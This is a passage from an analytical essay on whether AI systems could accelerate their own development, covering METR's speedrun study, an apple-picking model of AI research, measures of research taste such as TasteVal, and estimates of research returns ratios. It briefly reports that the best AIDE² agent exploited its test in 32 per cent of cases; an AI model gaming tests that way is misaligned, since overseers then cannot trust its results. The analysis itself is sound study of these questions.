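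The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the ideas from these two models, but described them as mostly "fiddling with knobs". The maintainer especially liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which is the kind of change people often contribute. Other changes, such as stopping training as soon as the error reached the target, worked only because they fitted that exact target, so a laboratory couldn't expect them to help it train a better successor.

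METR ran only one round, so the study can't show whether a second would have gained as much. Record 78 already included some improvements made by AI, and METR expected this to reduce what the agents could add. Returns also fell within each run. For the newer models, each doubling of spending brought roughly the same improvement, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 gained about as much as going from $500 to $1,000 but cost twice as much.

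The human contributors, by contrast, needed about as much work to make a 1 per cent improvement when the record was three minutes as when it was a minute and a half. This suggests that β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, was close to zero over that range, though METR doubts that it would stay there over a wider one. People also went on to beat all of the agents' results, so the agents slowed down while there were still improvements to find. This suggests that the limit was in the agents rather than the problem.

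However, The Decoder notes that METR did not test newer models such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and that Anthropic reports Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends. METR's study therefore probably underestimates what agents could do by late 2026. It also doesn't show whether newer models merely get further before slowing down or keep making progress as people do.

### Why an early spurt may fade

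AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why this could produce a temporary growth spurt instead of self-sustaining acceleration.

The first concerns processes that training can't do without. Suppose it involves two, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂. Their compute costs add up, so overall efficiency, A, follows the equation

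1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, so A is 1 and each process accounts for half the cost. AI then doubles A₂ every round but can't improve A₁.

| Round | A₂ | Total compute cost (1/A) | Overall efficiency (A) | Gain in A this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.63 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 16 | 0.56 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 4 | 32 | 0.53 | 1.88 | 6% |
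| 5 | 64 | 0.52 | 1.94 | 3% |

Overall efficiency can never exceed 2, however good AI becomes at the second process. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in A₂ raises A by about 0.5 per cent, because the second process makes up half the cost. After five rounds it makes up only 3 per cent of the cost, so the same improvement raises A by only about 0.03 per cent. Even this is optimistic, because the example assumes that A₂ keeps doubling when the models doing the work have almost stopped improving. To restart the spurt, AI would have to improve the first process as well.

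A low ceiling can end the spurt even sooner. If the second process were already at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency at the start of the example, A₂ could only rise from 2 to 4, taking A to 1.33, and no improvement would be left for the second round. Some parts of AI development have more room to improve. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700.

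Google's AlphaEvolve, an agent that runs on Gemini models, shows how both limits could apply in practice. Cunningham and Shetty report that it sped up an important routine in Gemini's training by 23 per cent. This is closer to Chalmers's loop than improving a toy model is, because the savings can go towards training Gemini's successors. But if the routine accounted for 5 per cent of training compute, a 23 per cent speed-up would reduce the total by only about 1 per cent, and even making the routine instantaneous would save only 5 per cent.

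AI may help most where results are easy to check. An agent can quickly find out whether a trained model answers faster or does better with different instructions, but testing whether a new architecture works at the largest scale can require a very expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to speed up easily checked work first. If architectures are the bottleneck, that work will speed up progress briefly, and then progress will stall.

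### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare AI research to picking apples. People can reach every apple, though slowly. An agent picks quickly and cheaply but can't reach above a certain height. The low apples are the improvements the agent can find, whether or not people would consider them easy.

Let h be the share of apples within the agent's reach, X the spending on people and Y the spending on agents. The constants p and a are the rates at which people and agents find apples. The share still on the tree is then

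h × e^(−pX − aY) + (1 − h) × e^(−pX)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach. Suppose the agent can reach 30 per cent of the apples and finds those within its reach ten times as fast as people do for the same money. With p = 0.1 and a = 1 for each $1,000 spent, the shares picked are:

| Spending | Agent alone | People alone |
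|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $3,400 | 29% | 29% |
| $6,800 | 30% | 49% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is about $3,400, meaning that up to that point it is as good as a person with the same budget. Doubling the spending on people adds 20 percentage points, but running the agent a second time adds only about one, because the first run already achieves nearly everything the agent can. The cheapest plan is to spend about $1,350 on the agent and everything after that on people.

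In the apple-picking model, each new generation of AI brings a one-time jump in progress. Laboratories use the new agents until the gains get too small, then return to human research until the next generation arrives. AI can make discoveries at the frontier in this model, but it can't replace people. Jones's model gives a different result when every gain in efficiency adds more AI researchers, because in that model those researchers can do all the work.

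The loop can still sustain itself if picking apples makes the next agent taller. Suppose each apple adds one centimetre to the next agent's reach, and the latest agent reaches 10 centimetres higher than the one before. If there are 12 apples in those extra 10 centimetres, the next agent gains 12 centimetres, and if the branches stay as full, the one after gains 14.4. If there are only 8 apples, the gains shrink to 8 centimetres, then 6.4, and eventually total 50, including the original 10. The gains grow only if there is more than one apple per centimetre at the agent's current height. An agent might therefore amplify itself for several generations, then reach a sparse part of the tree and stop.

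Evidence from the speedruns fits this picture fairly well. Prime Intellect ran agents on another version of the NanoGPT contest and found them very good at tuning settings and combining existing methods. But they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. This suggests that human discoveries put new improvements within an agent's reach, a possibility that Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge but leave out of the model. If people keep contributing, agents may not stall completely, but their progress would depend on that human work.

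METR's results only partly fit the apple-picking model. The older AI models levelled off, as it predicts, but the newer ones kept gaining about the same amount with each doubling of spending. This is a steep decline in returns, but not a fixed limit. The study is also not an independent test of the apple-picking model, since Cunningham and Shetty worked on both.

### Tasks that train a better programmer

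The best case for self-amplification starts from the fact that a computer can check much of a programmer's work. Developers can reward a model whenever its program passes a test, and can do so far more often than people could mark its answers. This makes easily checked skills like programming relatively easy to train.

Progress in optimising code has been fast. Boston Global Forum's *When Intelligence Builds Itself* describes a test in which a leading laboratory asks each new model to speed up its own training code. The best result rose from about three times the original speed in mid-2025 to about 52 times in early 2026. The starting code must have been quite inefficient, so we shouldn't expect a similar gain in a laboratory's best code. The results show that optimisation skill can rise a great deal between generations, but they don't show how much of the rise came from work by earlier models.

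AI has also outperformed the best human work in some cases. Cunningham and Shetty cite TTT-Discover, a system that keeps training while it works on a problem. It made a routine used in protein-structure prediction more than 15 per cent faster than the best version people had written. In July 2026 Amazon announced that an automated research system from the company Recursive had beaten a two-year human leaderboard record. Evidently, people had missed some improvements in these areas that the systems could find.

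Programming skill might also amplify itself through the design of training tasks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could help design the environments in which developers train future models. A training environment for programming contains a task, the software needed to attempt it and a way to check the answer, and much of this is code. A better programmer could therefore build harder tasks with more reliable checks, and a successor trained on them could become a better programmer too. This route to self-amplification is more direct than faster training code, because the successor practises the same skill that was used to build the tasks.

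The tasks would have to keep improving as the models did. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that self-improvement usually slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. Zhang and colleagues' solution is to let the evaluators evolve along with the agents. This could remove one limit on self-improvement, but the evaluators would then have to get better too.

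Bad checks could also train the wrong skill. The best AIDE² agent exploited the test in 32 per cent of cases, and a model rewarded for such tricks would get better at passing tests without becoming a better programmer. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that language models often can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and may make it worse. Running a program provides some of that feedback by showing whether it passes its tests, but deciding whether the tests are worth passing takes research judgement as much as programming skill.

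## Testing general research ability

General research ability covers the decisions outside coding: choosing a problem, designing an informative experiment, judging the result, and changing direction when an approach isn't working. Researchers often call the judgement behind these decisions "research taste". General research ability seems a stronger candidate for G than programming skill because it covers the steps where programming skill isn't enough. The agents that METR tested on the NanoGPT speedrun could write working code, but they mostly chose to adjust settings. An agent with better judgement about experiments might have gained more with the same code and budget.

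Research ability is also harder to test. A program passes or fails its tests within minutes, but it may take years to find out whether a problem was worth choosing, and experienced researchers disagree about it in the meantime.

### Taste as a saving of compute

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures research taste, one part of general research ability, by how much compute a researcher needs to reach a given result. This scale has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful. If an expert reaches a score after 20 hours of chip time and a model reaches it after 10, the model has twice the expert's taste by this measure.

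Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents to keep coding skill out of the measurement. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements and runs them, and the Researcher interprets the reports. The eight tasks are drawn from AI research and include selecting training data and refining a trained model. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

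The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste of this baseline (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost. Among leading models, taste doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. But when Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores and ignored compute, scores relative to the expert doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Leading models have therefore become much quicker at reaching good results, but their final results have not improved as sharply.

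Quicker results matter because a shortage of compute for experiments could stall the loop. In the earlier example, where labour's share was only 30 per cent and the number of experiments stayed fixed, m was 0.9 and progress slowed. Better taste gets more progress from each hour of compute. If taste grows in proportion to A^τ, m becomes 0.9 + 0.7τ, which is above 1 when τ is more than one-seventh. Progress would then accelerate if each doubling of efficiency came with a rise in taste of more than about 10 per cent. However, TasteVal measures savings when experiments run one after another, and these are not equivalent to having more chips. A bigger cluster lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but it doesn't give researchers more rounds of results to learn from.

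TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of problem, since every task comes with a goal and a score. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to check and give quick feedback, the kind on which we expect AI to do best.

### Judging ideas before anyone has tried them

Where there is no score, an alternative is to ask experts. Si, Yang and Hashimoto did this in a 2025 study with more than a hundred language processing researchers. Kanke (2026) recounts in *rTaste* that experts in blind comparisons rated language models' ideas as more novel than people's, but the models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out.

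Experts also disagree with each other. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement reached 68 per cent, but only for judgements in which they reported strong confidence.

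Baig and colleagues built a test from 92 pairs of proposals in which one was clearly preferred, and estimated that an experienced researcher would get 77 per cent right. Claude Fable 5 got 60 per cent, and every other model scored within the range expected from guessing. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The test counts an answer as right if it agrees with one researcher's considered opinion, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks where it disagreed with them.

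Models seem to do better at judging finished papers. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* describes a system that carries out research from idea to written paper. Its automated reviewer, which combines five separate model reviews, predicted a conference's decisions with 69 per cent accuracy, weighting accepted and rejected papers equally. Human reviewers in a comparable study agreed with each other 66 per cent of the time. But a finished paper includes results that a researcher doesn't have when choosing what to work on.

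A model can learn to predict research results if enough past outcomes are recorded. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas with their benchmark scores, then asked models which idea in each pair did better. Training raised a small model's accuracy from 30 to 77.1 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5.

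This suggests that research taste could be self-amplifying, because a laboratory could use the outcomes of its agents' experiments to train the next model's judgement. Mule and colleagues did not test this, since their outcomes came from existing research. They also asked only which method would perform best on a given benchmark, and a model could become excellent at that without learning which benchmarks are worth pursuing.

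### Choosing the next step

Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own staff. It reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. Several Claude models saw the work up to each of these moments and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

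Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person's choice had room for improvement, so these results don't mean that Claude makes better research decisions than people. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. Suppose a model wins 64 per cent of comparisons when the researcher's decision is weak and 20 per cent when it is strong. If a quarter of the researcher's decisions are weak, the model wins 31 per cent overall. It would win half only if about 68 per cent of the researcher's decisions were weak.

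Anthropic used the comparison mainly to track progress between models, and it is reasonable evidence for that. It is fairly noisy, since a percentage based on 129 moments has a standard error of about four points. The judge also came from the same family as the models it judged, although the low score on the strong moments suggests it did not simply favour Claude.

Kanke studied how well models choose among their own ideas. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold, and ranked them. Each model did this once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies. Separate agents then ran every experiment they could, including the lowest-ranked ones. Three models assessed the results and judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new.

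The models were much better at proposing experiments than at choosing between them. The experiment a model ranked first was the most valuable of its five in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. But the experiment it wrote down first was the most valuable about as often, so the ranking added little, if anything. A model's predictions were also not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of itself that had seen only the paper and the proposals, so its reading and searching gave it no detectable advantage. Kanke had no human baseline, and models supplied all the assessments, so we can't tell whether people would have chosen better.

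### Choosing the problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave autonomous agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Success is measured by how much of the gap is closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic, two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute.

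The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, which is strong evidence that AI can direct research on a well-specified problem. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Wen and colleagues present the project as a way to free people for the vaguer, riskier work that most needs their judgement.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, studied what models propose when they have more freedom. They gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI and software research, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers researchers published between January and August 2026. They scored the human papers against one another in the same way to set a human baseline. The models reached about 26 per cent of that baseline in the literature they cited and 18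 per cent in their ideas. They often chose the same problems as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Collecting up to 17 times as many proposals did not come close to closing the gap.

A proposal that matches no human paper could be ahead of its time. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers blind, and the unmatched proposals did worst. This makes it less likely that the models were finding overlooked opportunities, but the test relies on the kind of expert judgement that proved unreliable in the study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto. The six models included cheap ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the strongest models may do better.

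Laboratories still leave these choices to people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes AI systems that propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. An earlier METR assessment, which Kanke cites, found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. AI is taking over much of the other work. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

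### The limits that AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty was validation, since AI can easily produce many ideas but may not be able to tell which are good. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Kanke's results fit this worry fairly well, since 44 per cent of the proposed experiments appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups and only 5 per cent opened a new direction.

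Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data came up in five. One researcher at a leading company described a "bootstrapping level" that models must reach before they can improve themselves. The researcher gave models' ability to rank their own answers as a simple example, and expected human time to stop being a major constraint beyond that level. This idea is close to Chalmers's takeoff condition. Based on Kanke's evidence, leading models had not clearly reached that level for research experiments by October 2026.

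Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Field and colleagues chose participants for variety rather than at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed. They held the interviews before most of the models discussed here were released, so the interviews are better evidence of where researchers expected difficulties than of what AI can do now.

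Anthropic argues that AI's lack of research taste might matter less than it seems. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. If people still did that part and it made up 5 per cent of the work, the speed-up would be limited to 20 times. That would be an enormous change, but further acceleration would require people to work faster or AI to take over the remaining decisions. Anthropic also reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, as we would expect if choosing between them is becoming the bottleneck.

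### From one model's judgement to the next

None of these studies shows that better judgement in one model produced better judgement in its successor. TasteVal shows taste rising rapidly from one release to the next, but the later models also had more compute and human work behind them. Better taste in the earlier models may have contributed, but we can't tell how much from the trend alone.

On TasteVal's definition, doubling taste is worth as much as doubling the compute for experiments. Strict tracking would therefore require each doubling of that compute to at least double the taste of the best model a laboratory can build. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips doubles about every seven months. If compute for experiments grew at the same rate and caused the whole improvement in taste, then by a rough calculation each doubling of compute brought half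 a doubling of taste before December 2025 and about 2.3 doublings after that. The first figure is below the one doubling required, and the second is well above it. But laboratories also hired more researchers and ran larger training runs, so experiments can't explain all of the improvement. The faster trend is also less than a year old.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their own estimate into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of AI progress. This raised the probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which improving taste is enough to keep progress accelerating, from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this substitution naive. It assumes that the recent trend will continue and that TasteVal reflects taste in real frontier research. TasteVal also did not test how one generation's taste affects the next, so that link comes from the forecasting model.

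Other measures don't show a steady rise. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, the models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the later ones. In the field of machine learning systems, with no assigned topic, Llama 4 Scout from April 2025 scored 4.3 per cent for matching ideas and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from July 2026 scored 1.4 per cent. The human level was 13.6 per cent. This shows that newer models aren't automatically better on every measure of taste, but not that taste is declining at the frontier, since neither model was the strongest of its time.

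A more direct test could adapt TasteVal's set-up. Two models with different levels of taste could each direct the training of a new model, using the same Coder and amount of compute. The two new models would then take TasteVal as Researchers. If the model with better taste consistently produced a successor with proportionately better taste, that would be good evidence for strict tracking. The experiment would need far more than 40 hours on one chip, because a model trained on that budget would be too weak to do research. The closest existing experiment is Weco's, in which an improved research agent made progress faster but did not end up with a significantly better successor.

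### Narrow and broad capabilities

General research ability includes biology, physics and other sciences as well as AI. Anthropic expects systems that can automate AI research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science. Chan and colleagues caution that advances in biology may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback than AI research, where an agent can change a training method and quickly see whether it worked. Anthropic also points out that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

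Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capability to improve algorithms from broad capabilities, which create value elsewhere. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency, A, adds two effects:

(effect of A on dA/dt) + (effect of narrow capability on dA/dt) × (effect of A on narrow capability) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity. The first is the percentage change in the rate of improvement when A rises by 1 per cent and narrow capability is held fixed. The second effect comes through the AI systems, as better algorithms make them more capable and they then find further improvements. The total corresponds to m in the growth equation. The total doesn't include broad capability, so AI research could accelerate even if AI became no better at biology.

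Broad capability accelerates as well only if

m + s > 1

Cunningham and colleagues call the extra term, s, a superelasticity. It measures how the effect of better algorithms on broad capability changes as algorithms improve. If a 1 per cent gain in A always raises broad capability by the same percentage, s is 0 and the two conditions are identical. If that percentage shrinks as A grows, s is negative.

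Suppose m is 1.2. The table shows what happens after A has risen tenfold, relative to the start:

| s | m + s | Growth rate of A | Broad gain from 1% more A | Growth rate of broad capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.58 times | unchanged | 1.58 times |
| −0.1 | 1.1 | 1.58 times | 0.79 times | 1.26 times |
| −0.3 | 0.9 | 1.58 times | 0.50 times | 0.79 times |

In the last row, AI research is speeding up while progress in broad capability is slowing down. A constant negative s also puts a ceiling on broad capability. If a 1 per cent gain in A adds 1 per cent to broad capability at the start, and s stays at −0.3, broad capability can rise at most about 28-fold, however high A goes. With s at −0.1, the limit is about 22,000-fold, so broad capability could accelerate for a long way before reaching it.

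A shortage of data on practical skills could make s negative, but Cunningham and colleagues argue that the evidence points to a value near zero for AI capabilities as a whole. This is mildly encouraging for scientific progress in general, though it comes from an index of benchmark scores. Better algorithms could keep raising those scores at the same rate while improving judgement about drugs or materials by less and less.

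General research ability is therefore better treated as two capacities. The part that improves AI could act as G, while research ability in other sciences could rise with it as H. A model that becomes better at choosing experiments in cell biology doesn't become better at building its successor unless the same judgement also helps with AI research. Research on computer chips is a partial exception because better hardware can improve AI, but Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years. How closely H follows G depends on how far good judgement in one science carries over to others, which we can't learn from the tests of taste so far because they cover only AI and software.

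## Testing gains in the efficiency and number of AI researchers

If AI systems reached the level of a competent human researcher and their ability never improved further, they could still speed up AI research by becoming more compute-efficient, because the same chips could then run more of them. Most quantitative models of an intelligence explosion amplify the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run and keep each researcher's ability fixed. This number is easier to measure than research taste because it has a true zero and everyone can agree on what doubling it means.

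### How the loop works

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes the loop for the case where AI does all the research and the hardware stays the same. Whenever the AI researchers halve the compute they need, the same chips can run twice as many of them, and the larger workforce looks for the next improvement without waiting for new factories. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can do all the research, laboratories will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, and if they are right, takeoff would be easy by then.

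Eth and Davidson distinguish efficiency improvements, which let a system match earlier systems using less compute, from capability improvements, which let it do new things or old things better. The loop above needs only efficiency improvements. The distinction is blurry in practice, since a lab that halves the compute needed for training can either save the money or train a larger and more capable model. Eth and Davidson think capability improvements may have contributed more to AI progress, but these improvements are harder to quantify.

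Solomonoff's 1985 speed explosion, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last, is the earliest version of this loop. In his model the number of AI researchers grows because chips get faster, whereas in recent models it grows because the software needs less computing power. According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that infinitely many generations of machines can fit into a finite time even if speed does not grow exponentially from one generation to the next. If machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the total has no limit.

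Ord calls the modern version a "labour explosion" because nothing in it becomes more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on raising their own intelligence. The best plan would presumably combine the two. But this holds only if a huge workforce of fixed ability can keep finding improvements.

### Whether a workforce can have a cognitive capacity

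Chalmers doesn't count pure speed as intelligence, and two copies of a program have no better ideas than one. On this view, the number of AI researchers is a resource, like the number of chips, and his argument doesn't apply to it. Someone who thinks it does apply can reply that the capacity belongs to the whole group. A laboratory with 20,000 researchers can solve problems in a year that one with 10,000 can't, and the formal condition doesn't require a system to be a single mind.

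I think the defender is right about the formal condition, but crediting the capacity to a group makes a deadline necessary. Let G be the number of AI researchers that the laboratory can run, and G′ the largest number it could reach by improving its software. If all the researchers are equally able, a hundred of them will eventually find whatever ten thousand would have found, so without a deadline G′ doesn't depend on G at all. With a deadline of one year, it does. If the workforce stays the same size during the year, Jones's model gives

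(G′/G)^β = 1 + c × G^(λ−β)

where c is a positive constant. The improvement factor, G′/G, is always above 1, and it never falls as G rises if λ is at least as large as β. For this capacity, then, strict tracking holds exactly when the returns ratio, r, is at least 1. The philosophical test and the economic one nearly coincide, except that r = 1 gives steady growth and acceleration requires more.

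A more serious objection is that adding researchers may not make up for a lack of ability. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, similarly suggest that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world.

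Ho and Whitfill don't know whether modelling intelligence directly would make an explosion look more likely. A researcher who is twice as clever may accomplish far more than two ordinary ones, which would raise r. But if intelligence has grown much more slowly than efficiency, research has improved it less, which would lower r.

The same problem limits which target capacities would rise as the workforce grows. Millions of AI researchers could do a great deal of good work in biology if each could already do such work, but running more of them would not help much if none could. Ord points out that even unlimited compute might not let present architectures succeed in fields where no program can rate the quality of an answer.

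### Estimates of the returns ratio

If we accept the workforce as a candidate, the main question is whether r is above 1. Erdil and colleagues have the best data for computer chess. They studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They measured output as the fall in computing time needed to reach a given strength, which they calculated from Stockfish's rising Elo rating. They measured input as the number of tests that developers ran each day to check proposed changes.

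Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so dividing the growth rates gives an r of 2.4. This shortcut is reliable only when both quantities are growing exponentially at a steady rate. A statistical model that allowed for random fluctuations and sudden jumps, such as the one when Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The shortcut therefore overestimated r almost threefold in the one software field where Erdil and colleagues had enough data to check it. The estimate also uses tests, which are experiments, as the input instead of researchers, so it is better evidence about the returns to testing than about the returns to labour.

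For four other fields, they had only an average rate of progress and the number of people publishing papers. They used Bayesian methods, which combine data with prior assumptions, and warned that with so little data the results depend on those assumptions.

Ho and Whitfill used a similar method for language models and computer vision, but counted papers instead of authors. The table gives their results, as Tadepalli reports them, alongside those of Erdil and colleagues. The range for chess is a 95 per cent interval, and the others are 90 per cent.

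| Field | Measure of research input | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | tests run | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic solvers | authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Language models | papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

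Eth and Davidson estimated r at between 1 and 4 by comparing how fast software had improved in several fields with how fast research effort had grown. For language models, they assumed that the compute needed to train or run a model of a given ability halved about every six months. This was a compromise between an estimate of eight months for training, which left out later refinements to the models, and one of under four months for running costs, which included cheaper hardware. In a second Forethought report, Davidson and Houlden estimated r at 1.2 for computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

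Most of these central estimates are above 1, which is some evidence that the loop could accelerate. But the chess estimate, which comes from the most detailed data, is below 1, and most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Many of the estimates also leave out relevant research from other fields. For example, the residual connections in today's language models, which carry information past some of a network's layers, drew heavily on work in computer vision, which a count of only language papers would miss. Ho and Whitfill think including more outside research might raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research in AI companies.

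They also tried a measure closer to a real laboratory, using OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers since late 2022. They assumed that compute accounts for two-thirds of research input. The growth rates of spending and staff give an r of about 0.96, compared with 1.89 when they counted papers. Both ways of counting are reasonable, and the twofold difference between them is enough to change the conclusion.

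### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli's model accounts for both the number and ability of AI researchers by dividing AI research into many tasks. People can do all of these tasks, and AI's capability, α, is the share it can do. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Multiplying efficiency by the compute available for running AI researchers gives the supply of AI labour, X, measured in equivalent human researchers.

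The tasks are complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. For example, if people still have to choose a laboratory's experiments, speeding up coding soon stops helping, even if coding becomes instant. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is 0, the laboratory needs the tasks in fixed proportions, and as σ rises toward 1, they replace each other more easily.

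When σ is 0.5 and people do only the tasks that AI can't, total research output is

1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²/L)

where L is the number of human researchers. If AI can do so many tasks that its labour would be spread too thin, people go back to helping with some of them, and output is simply L + X. The table shows what happens when the human workforce counts as 1:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour | Research output |
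|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 10 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 100 | 3.96 |
| 90% | 1 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 11 |
| 99% | 100 | 101 |

Output rises a great deal only when AI can do more of the tasks and the amount of AI labour also grows. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can't raise output above 4, because people remain the bottleneck on the other half. Automating more tasks adds nothing if AI labour stays at 1, because the same small AI workforce has more to do.

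Over many rounds, this gives two returns ratios, and both must be above 1 for self-sustaining acceleration:

1. The efficiency ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. It is the familiar r, applied to the cost of running AI.
2. The capability ratio is the number of times the human bottleneck's ceiling on output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. The ceiling is L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), so when σ is 0.5, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises it fourfold.

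If the efficiency ratio is below 1, the supply of AI labour grows too slowly to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If the capability ratio is below 1, the tasks that still need humans increasingly limit progress. The lower ratio determines the long-run behaviour, so a high value for one can't make up for a low value for the other. The model never reaches full automation, but progress can accelerate without limit if the share of tasks done by humans keeps shrinking fast enough.

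### What recent data imply

Tadepalli estimates both ratios from growth rates in logarithmic points, where a rate of 0.69 a year means doubling every year. Efficiency grew at 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at leading AI laboratories grew at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. The efficiency ratio is therefore 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, which means that each doubling of research input made AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Sustaining the loop requires a factor of 2. In the model, cutting the efficiency ratio by about 6 per cent would prevent an explosion.

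The ratio depends heavily on what counts as research input. Research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23 per cent a year, and dividing by that figure would give a ratio above 4. Adding compute for experiments to the laboratories' own staff raises input growth to about 1.15 and lowers the ratio to 0.80. Tadepalli acknowledges that the figures for efficiency and staff come from different periods.

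Nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that AI completes half the time. In METR's January 2026 release, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to better software and the rest to more compute. He then estimates how much work lies in longer tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. With σ at 0.61, the capability ratio is 3.45.

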